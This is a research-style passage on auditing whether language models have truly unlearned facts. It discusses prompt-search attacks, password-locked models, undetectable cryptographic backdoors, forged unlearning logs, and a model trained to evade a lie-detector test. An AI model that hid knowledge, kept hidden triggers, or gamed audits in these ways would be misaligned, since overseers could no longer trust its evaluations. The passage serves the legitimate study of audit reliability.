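In a second, more worrying experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then optimized a prefix on that model using seven of the questions. When they added the same prefix to questions for the original Llama model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, though the prefix may instead have helped the model use biology it already knew. Either way, the original model had not undergone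 unlearning, so the gain could not have come from recovering unlearned answers.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the model has to answer. With an optimized prefix, an unlearned model reached 53.9% accuracy when Feng and colleagues looked only at the most probable answer letter, but 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. An auditor who reported only the first figure could mistake a change in letter preferences for recovered knowledge.

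### Hints in REBEL's prompts

REBEL's proposing model sees the hidden answer and is instructed not to include any direct part of it in a prompt, but the paper's examples show that it sometimes does.

One example is the search about Hina Ameen, where the hidden answer is that growing up in Karachi's varied landscape shaped her understanding of geology. Both published rewrites of the question mention Karachi and geology. The proposing model doesn't receive the unlearned model's replies, so it must have taken "Karachi" from the hidden answer. The reply that the judge finally counted as a leak mostly elaborates on information in the prompt. The reply to the original question, which the judge had rejected, was better evidence of retained knowledge, because the unlearned model produced "Karachi" without help.

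In another example, the hidden fact is that Nikolai Abilov identifies as LGBTQ+. The successful prompt omits his surname and asks for a fictional diary entry in which someone called Nikolai explores his identity and the challenges he faces in his community. A model that had never heard of Abilov could easily have written the same reply.

The instructions for WMDP go further by telling the proposing model to add "distinct keywords unique to the correct answer" if the unlearned model is undecided, and to write a scenario that makes a wrong option impossible if the unlearned model strongly prefers that option. A model could then choose correctly through reading comprehension alone. In one published example, the rewritten question asks about a different biological effect, so the right option no longer answers the original question.

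Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a search on a reference model. Such a search would have shown how often these hints produce false leaks. It would have been feasible for TOFU, since Reisizadeh and colleagues used a TOFU reference model with about a billion parameters, the same size as the models in the REBEL experiment.

### Answers the model can work out

Removing shared facts, as LUCID does, doesn't stop a model from inferring an answer that the retained text suggests but never states. TOFU is especially prone to this because GPT-4 wrote all 200 author profiles in a similar style. One leak REBEL found is that Rajeev Majumdar sets most of his novels in South Asia, which a model could reasonably guess from his name.

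Feng and colleagues tested the effect of such patterns on Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author and trained the model on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy also rose significantly on questions left out of training, which they attribute to patterns across the whole dataset.

In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on open questions. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set, along with indirect versions that leave out the author's name. GPT-4o judged each reply five times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the share of replies judged to be leaks.

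| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Reference model | 23.75% | 3.60% |
| ECO | 12.75% | 13.85% |
| NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% |
| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |

The reference model appeared to leak almost a quarter of the answers, though it had seen none of them. The judge's instructions excluded anything a person could guess from the question, but some guesses still counted as leaks. For example, one question asks how Baku inspired the invented author Elvin Mammadov. The reference model's answer described the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere, which closely matches the hidden answer but would suit almost any large city.

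NPO's 8.5% on direct questions isn't evidence of residual knowledge, since a model without that knowledge scored much higher. RMU's rate on direct questions is even lower, but its rate on indirect questions is four times the reference model's and close to the original model's. This is good evidence that RMU suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it.

Kim, Kim and colleagues argue instead that matching a reference model isn't a sufficient goal. A company might reasonably want a rule against its model revealing someone's details, even by guessing. But a correct guess would break that rule without showing that unlearning had failed to remove a memory.

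### How far to trust the judge

In a manual review by Rybak and colleagues, an expert compared the judge model's verdicts with the hidden answers and found no false positives among replies that scored 0.95 or higher. Replies that scored around 0.80 contained traces of the answer, but the judge conservatively classed them as not leaked. The paper concludes that errors mostly make the reported success rates too low.

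The review leaves some doubt, because the paper doesn't say how many replies were checked, and an appendix describes one false positive, the made-up book title for Moshe Ben-David. A search this large also needs an extremely accurate judge. If the judge wrongly reported a leak in one out of 1,000 replies, with each error independent, a full search of 4,220 prompts would produce at least one false leak for 98.5% of facts.

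REBEL's results suggest that the judge was far more accurate than that, at least on some models. With GradDiff, 367 facts went through the whole search without a leak, which means the judge rejected about 1.55 million replies. However, GradDiff often produces gibberish, which is easier to reject than a fluent answer that is nearly right.

Even a perfect judge can establish only that a reply contains the answer. REBEL's judge has no instruction to discount information that the prompt supplied, so it could correctly find "Karachi" in a reply but wrongly treat it as something the model remembered.

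### Controls for a search

The most useful control is to run the whole search again on a reference model. Sending it only the prompts that worked on the unlearned model would show whether those prompts contain hints, but not whether the search found them by luck. Both searches need the same maximum budget and stopping rule.

The proposing model shouldn't be given the hidden answer. Even then, information about the answer can leak into the prompts, because the judge has the answer and its scores determine which prompts the search keeps. Choosing one prompt out of 4,220 can convey about 12 bits, enough to identify one answer among roughly 4,000. To avoid this, an auditor can develop prompt styles on some facts and then test them, unchanged, on facts that the search never used.

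People should check a sample of replies from both models without knowing which model wrote each one. They need to see the prompts to reject answers the prompts gave away. The sample should also include replies that the judge rejected, since it rejected the first reply about Karachi, which was a real leak.

Outside auditors rarely have a reference model, but they can invent facts. For example, an auditor could make up 50 more authors, give each a birthplace and a profession, and run the same search for those details. No model can have learned them, so every one the search recovers is a false leak.

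Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested a version of this control that uses output probabilities. They trained small language models on made-up facts, had them unlearn some, and compared how well the models predicted those facts and similar ones they had never seen. A model that predicted the unlearned facts clearly better had probably retained something. The test flagged the model before unlearning in all 45 runs and wrongly flagged the reference model in one.

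The test needs enough invented facts to produce a small p-value. With four forgotten facts and four invented ones, there are only 70 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Yang and Yeung were comparing up to 20 unlearned models at a time and needed a p-value of 1/400, so the test couldn't rule out any of their 820 models. With 16 invented facts, it ruled out 498. Extra invented facts don't require any training, so an auditor can use many of them.

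The invented answers also have to be as hard to guess as the forgotten ones. On TOFU, the forgotten answers were much easier for the reference model to predict than Yang and Yeung's new questions and answers. Their test therefore rejected every unlearned model they tried, including any that might have forgotten the facts completely.

Using both controls makes sense where possible. A reference model shows how easily the forgotten facts can be guessed, but it may guess more readily than an unlearned model that tends to refuse. Asking the unlearned model about invented facts measures how often that model produces false leaks.

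### When 30% becomes 10%

Suppose a search recovers 30% of the 400 facts that a model was meant to unlearn. Without a control, an auditor would report that the model had retained at least 120 facts. But the same search also recovers 22%, or 88 facts, from a reference model that never saw any of the 400.

If the unlearned model produces false leaks at the same rate, and every retained fact leaks, the retained share $r$ satisfies

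$$r + 0.22(1-r) = 0.30 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{0.08}{0.78} \approx 10\%$$

The estimate falls from 120 facts to about 41. It is imprecise, because chance could move the gap of eight percentage points by about six in either direction. If the audit tested only 100 facts, the margin would be about 12 points, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the model had retained nothing.

Comparing the two models fact by fact would help. Suppose 70 facts leaked from both models, 50 only from the unlearned model and 18 only from the reference model. The 70 are probably easy to guess or appear in the prompts. The auditor should examine the 50 first, although some of those will be lucky guesses too.

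The 22% also comes from one reference model. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt their reference models several times, the probabilities of individual facts varied noticeably between rebuilds. If a second reference model scored 26% in this example, the estimate of retained knowledge would fall from about 10% to 5%.

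## What a finite black-box audit can and cannot establish

One well-controlled leak proves that an unlearned model can still reveal a fact it was meant to forget. Random sampling can support the claim that the model rarely does so on a certain kind of question, but no finite set of prompts can prove that the knowledge is gone.

| Claim | What supports it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can still state Abilov's birthplace | One leak that the controls can't explain | Evidence that it was a false leak |
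| Fewer than 1% of direct questions about the forgotten authors cause a leak | 300 such questions, chosen at random, with no leaks | A larger sample with a higher leak rate |
| The model retains nothing about the forgotten authors | Assumptions about how the developer made the model, as well as test results | A single real leak |

### The limit after zero leaks

Suppose a share $p$ of the questions in a large collection would cause a leak, and an auditor sends $n$ of them, chosen independently at random. The chance of seeing no leaks is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

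$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Random questions, no leaks | Upper limit on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true leak rate were 3% or higher, an audit of 100 questions would have at most a 5% chance of finding no leaks. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3%, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't help here because, when no leaks are found, it is zero regardless of how many questions the auditor sent.

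A low leak rate can still mean many leaks. If an auditor tested 100 of the 16,912 facts in LUCID's news audit, with one question each, and found no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate would be about 3%, so about 500 of the facts could still leak. This limit assumes that the judge model detects every leak. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 3.75%.

### Why 69,609 questions are not 69,609 trials

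LUCID's news audit has 69,609 questions. If a model answered all of them without a leak, the formula would give an upper limit of about 0.004%, or one question in 23,000. That limit would be far too low, because the questions are not independent. They cover only 16,912 facts, and a model that fails a question about who directs the Tarvo Botanical Garden will probably also fail the other questions about that appointment. If all the questions about a fact had the same result, there would be at most 16,912 trials, and the limit would be at least four times higher.

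Results for different facts can also be correlated. For example, a filter that blocks an author's name will block nearly every TOFU question about that author. The largest forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors, so it could amount to only 20 independent trials, which would raise the upper limit from 0.75% to 14%.

A bigger problem is that LUCID's questions aren't a random sample of all the questions someone could ask. From a clean result, the auditor would learn how the model did on those questions, but couldn't put a limit on how often it would fail on other types, such as inverse questions. Writing more questions in the same way wouldn't solve this.

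An auditor would do better to define a mixture of questions in advance. For each probe, the auditor could pick a fact and one of six question types at random, then write a single question of that type about that fact. If 300 such probes produced no leaks, the auditor could reasonably claim a leak rate below 1% for that mixture.

Even then, the limit would not apply to prompts an adversary chooses. REBEL found leaks for 88 facts in a model that had leaked nothing on the original TOFU questions. Some of those may be false leaks, but the two results don't conflict. If one wording in 2,000 leaks a fact, a single random question will almost never reveal it, but someone who tries 4,220 random wordings has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does.

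### Two models with the same replies

The case against proving removal with prompts rests on two premises:

1. The auditor's verdict depends only on a finite set of prompts and the model's replies to them.
2. For any such set, there is a possible model that replies to every prompt in it exactly as a truly ignorant model would, but states the forgotten fact in reply to some other prompt.

The auditor would have to give both models the same verdict, and it would be wrong for one of them.

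For Abilov, one such pair is the reference model and a copy with an added rule that makes it answer "Astana" whenever the prompt contains a certain ten-token password. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible passwords. Adaptive search doesn't help, because the two models give the same replies, so the search follows the same path with both unless it happens to hit the password. Prompt length is limited, so an auditor could in theory try every possible prompt, but never in practice.

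One could object that the second premise only makes such a model possible, and it may still be very unlikely. A developer who applies NPO to a forget set usually doesn't know what the auditor will ask, so there is little reason to expect the remaining knowledge to show up only on questions the audit leaves out. The leaks researchers find after ordinary unlearning often affect whole types of question, such as inverse questions, so a varied audit has a good chance of finding them.

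How convincing this is depends on how the developer made the model. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model retained the facts. Tests on other models known to have retained facts show that the audit finds a leak in 90% of them. After a clean result, the chance that this model retained the facts is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

Now suppose the developer trained the model to pass, and the audit catches only 10% of such models. The chance after a clean result would be 47%, so the auditor would have learned almost nothing from the audit.

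Models that hide abilities in this way already exist. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) tested one that other researchers had "password-locked", so it performs badly unless the prompt contains a password.

### Triggers that a search can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding a hidden trigger in a classifier can be computationally infeasible for an auditor. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A customer who buys a signature from the company can hide it in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and the model then approves the loan.

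Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one application for which the altered model's output differs from the original's, even by reading the weights. However, someone reading the weights might notice that the model contains a signature check, because this design includes nothing to hide it.

The proof assumes a malicious trainer, a tester with limited computing power, and the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues also hid triggers from testers who can see the whole model, but only in two simple kinds of network and under further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. They didn't study language models or unlearning, but in principle a provider could put a similar signature check in front of a language model that had retained everything. An auditor sending prompts would then have no practical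 way to find the trigger.

A leak that only the key holder can cause may be tolerable if unlearning is meant to keep the public from learning something dangerous. The same leak is a clear failure if someone has asked a company to delete their home address, because the company can still retrieve the address.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a developer can't create such a strong trigger just by training on labeled examples. If a certain number of examples is enough to teach a model to recognize the trigger, a defender with the same number of similar examples can repeat the training and get a working detector. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the trigger followed an easy secret rule, and neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

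This is little help to a black-box auditor, who has neither the weights nor a collection of known triggers. Working out a trigger's rule from examples is also different from discovering that a model has a trigger. The proof doesn't cover the designs by Goldwasser and colleagues, which don't rely on labeled examples to install the trigger.

### Checking what the developer did

If replies can't prove that knowledge is gone, an auditor could ask for evidence of how the developer removed it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a dishonest developer can forge such evidence. In ordinary training, each update to the weights depends on an average over a small batch of examples, and two different batches can produce almost the same update. The developer can therefore take the log of the original training run and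 replace every batch that contains a deleted record with one that lacks the record but has nearly the same effect. The edited log appears to show that the model never used the record, although the weights haven't changed.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither a model's weights nor a training log can prove unlearning. They argue that an outsider can audit only whether the developer ran a particular algorithm, and that this might require cryptographic proof of the computation. Their argument assumes that an adversarial developer has the full training log and trains in small batches, and that the verifier allows small numerical errors. It concerns which data influenced the model, not which facts it can output. An answer that gives Astana as Abilov's birthplace is therefore evidence of a leak whatever the log contains.

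In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to defeat two kinds of check on unlearning. In the first, people put marked, mislabeled examples in their own data, request deletion, and test whether the mark still changes the model's output. In the second, the provider hands over a log of retraining and a verifier repeats the steps.

Their main method retrains without the deleted data, but it chooses retained examples that resemble the deleted ones. It passes the log check with no error. The marked-data check accepted it with a probability of at least 99.7%, about the same as for honest retraining. A faster method that edits the old log passes the log check only if the verifier tolerates small errors, and the marked-data check almost always detects it.

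The evidence that the main method preserves deleted information is much weaker than the evidence that it passes the audit. On deleted images from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, the original model scored 100 out of 100 and an honestly retrained model scored 83.6. The models from the main method scored 82.4 and 83.8, depending on how it chose the replacement examples. The experiments covered only image classifiers, assumed that the provider controlled the whole training process, and left out ordinary evaluation measures. They don't directly show how a language model could pass a prompt-based audit.

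Providers have a realistic motive to cheat. Zhang and colleagues point out that cheating can save computing costs and avoid making the model worse. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes the honesty of companies that offer unlearning as often questionable.

Some algorithms come with a mathematical guarantee. If $U$ is the unlearned model, $R$ is a model that a suitable training procedure produces from the retain set alone, and $S$ is any set of possible models, the simplest version requires

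$$P(U \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R \in S) \quad\text{and}\quad P(R \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(U \in S)$$

The two are statistically identical when $\varepsilon$ is zero, but when it is 50, the probabilities can differ by a factor of more than $10^{21}$, so the guarantee is worthless.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) presents a test that can refute such a guarantee. An auditor randomly picks about half of a group of data batches, has the developer's algorithm train on them and then unlearn them, and tries to guess from the final model which batches were picked. The auditor repeats this many times and calculates a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ from the number of correct guesses. The bounds were very small for algorithms with a proven guarantee, but often above 50 or 60 for those without one.

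A small bound is consistent with good unlearning but can't prove it, because a better guesser might raise the bound. The test also requires many rounds of training and unlearning, which would take a great deal of compute for a large language model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried it on images and Shakespeare text.

### When developers train on the probes

Once an auditor publishes a list of questions, a developer can train a model to pass them, even without intending to cheat. PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful questions and answers, has a separate test set, but Thaker and colleagues found papers that claimed success on it after testing models on the questions used for training. They recommend holding some benchmark questions back.

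Holding back questions of the same kind may not be enough to expose a flaw in an unlearning method. Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier to detect forget-set questions, using half of the multiple-choice questions from WMDP and from a general exam. On the other half, the system's accuracy on WMDP biology was 31.7%, almost the same as RMU's 31.2% on the full set and far below the original model's 63.7%. But when they trained the classifier on WMDP's source articles instead, it did no better than chance at sorting the questions. This suggests that the first classifier relied on features of the questions, so new questions in the same format wouldn't have revealed that reliance.

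Automatic generation makes questions easy to replace, but developers can also train against a published generator. A developer could run LUCID on the forget set, train the model to refuse all the questions, and probably do well on a new batch from the same instructions. An auditor can make this harder by publishing the overall design but keeping some question types secret until the test. Questions that have already exposed leaks are useful for repairing a model but shouldn't be used to judge whether the repair worked. When Ko and colleagues repaired a model using the failures they had found, they still found more in every new search.

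### What access to internals adds

Several recent methods look for remaining knowledge inside the model. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained simple classifiers to decide from a model's activations whether a text came from the forget set. They estimated how much of the information needed for that decision was present in both the original and the unlearned model. If half the texts come from the forget set, this shared information is at most one bit.

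For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the TOFU questions, the shared information was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. It was 0.002 for the reference model, so the measure passes an important control.

The shared information also helps predict which models are vulnerable. Its correlation with attack success ranged from 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data. If these are ordinary correlations, it accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in attack success. One attack retrained the model on a few harmless examples, and the other altered its activations to stop it from refusing. Neither used prompts, so the results may be most relevant to someone who has the weights.

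Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't certify removal. The method estimates a lower bound on the shared information, so a low score could mean that the classifiers missed some of it. It also detects whether a text belonged to the forget set, not whether the model can state the facts in that text.

Activation perturbation is meant to recover the answers themselves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, added random noise to the model's internal representation of a name such as "Harry Potter" and recorded the average change in its activations. They then added that change back while the model generated its answer, hoping the model would no longer avoid the question.

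This worked best in some cases but not in others. The table compares average ROUGE scores on the forgotten answers.

| Unlearned model | Question alone | Best result from changing the prompt's wording | Activation perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, two TOFU authors | 0.503 | 0.555 | 0.590 |
| Refusal training, 30 RWKU people | 0.456 | 0.805 | 0.525 |
| WHP, Harry Potter | 0.568 | 0.779 | 0.650 |

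In the last two rows, the best prompt simply told the model to act as an obedient assistant, which an auditor could do without access to the model's internals. The question sets were also small, with 16 questions for the two TOFU authors and 35 for Harry Potter. The method is sensitive to its settings. Applying it at layer 6 instead of layer 12 lowered the 0.590 to 0.394, worse than asking the question alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared settings on the same TOFU models that appear in their main results, so some of the gain could come from tuning.

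Dingeto adapted a test from criminal investigations, in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and the examiner looks for signs of recognition. The method gives the model a question with several answer options and records its activations at the end of each option. It finds the average difference between the activations for right and wrong options on questions the model is known to answer correctly, then uses that difference to identify which option the model recognizes in a new question.

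When eight models followed instructions to give wrong answers, the method still identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer. It also worked 93% of the time on the password-locked model, the kind of case that defeats prompt-based audits. After Dingeto used RMU to unlearn hazardous knowledge from a Gemma model, the rate fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer.

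That drop is weaker evidence of removal than it looks, because RMU deliberately alters activations and could disrupt a method that reads them even if the knowledge is still recoverable. The same problem could explain RMU's low score in the study by Goel and colleagues. Indirect questions exposed leaks from another RMU model in the test by Kim, Kim and colleagues, so it makes sense to combine internal measurements with varied prompts.

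Dingeto also trained a model to evade the test. Recognition fell to the level for unknown questions, but the model still answered 71% of questions when given its trigger. The method needs a list of candidate answers, and it can't distinguish knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it never had. The version that flags concealment also needs a copy of the model from before the change. Dingeto doesn't claim that a low score rules out relearning, since other researchers have recovered unlearned knowledge with a little extra training.

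### Testing through an API

An outside auditor usually reaches a model through an API, an interface that lets programs send it prompts. The audit then tests the model together with everything the provider has put around it, including hidden instructions, filters and search tools. A model behind the keyword filter that Thaker and colleagues wrote for TOFU would pass an audit of the original questions almost perfectly, even though every fact it was supposed to forget would still be in its weights.

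Relying on a filter may be acceptable if the aim is to stop users from obtaining the information, and Thaker and colleagues note that filters can work better in practice than changing the model. But a clean result through an API is not evidence about the weights alone. If the developer later releases the weights, or gives a business customer access without the filter, the auditor will have to test again. Leaks can be ambiguous too, because a chatbot with web search might have found somebody's birthplace on a public page.

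A provider can also change the filter or the model at any time, so the auditor should record the test date and the version tested. If the developer cooperates, it makes sense to send the same random sample of probes with the filters on and off. A much higher leak rate with the filters off would mean that the filters, rather than unlearning, are preventing most of the leaks.
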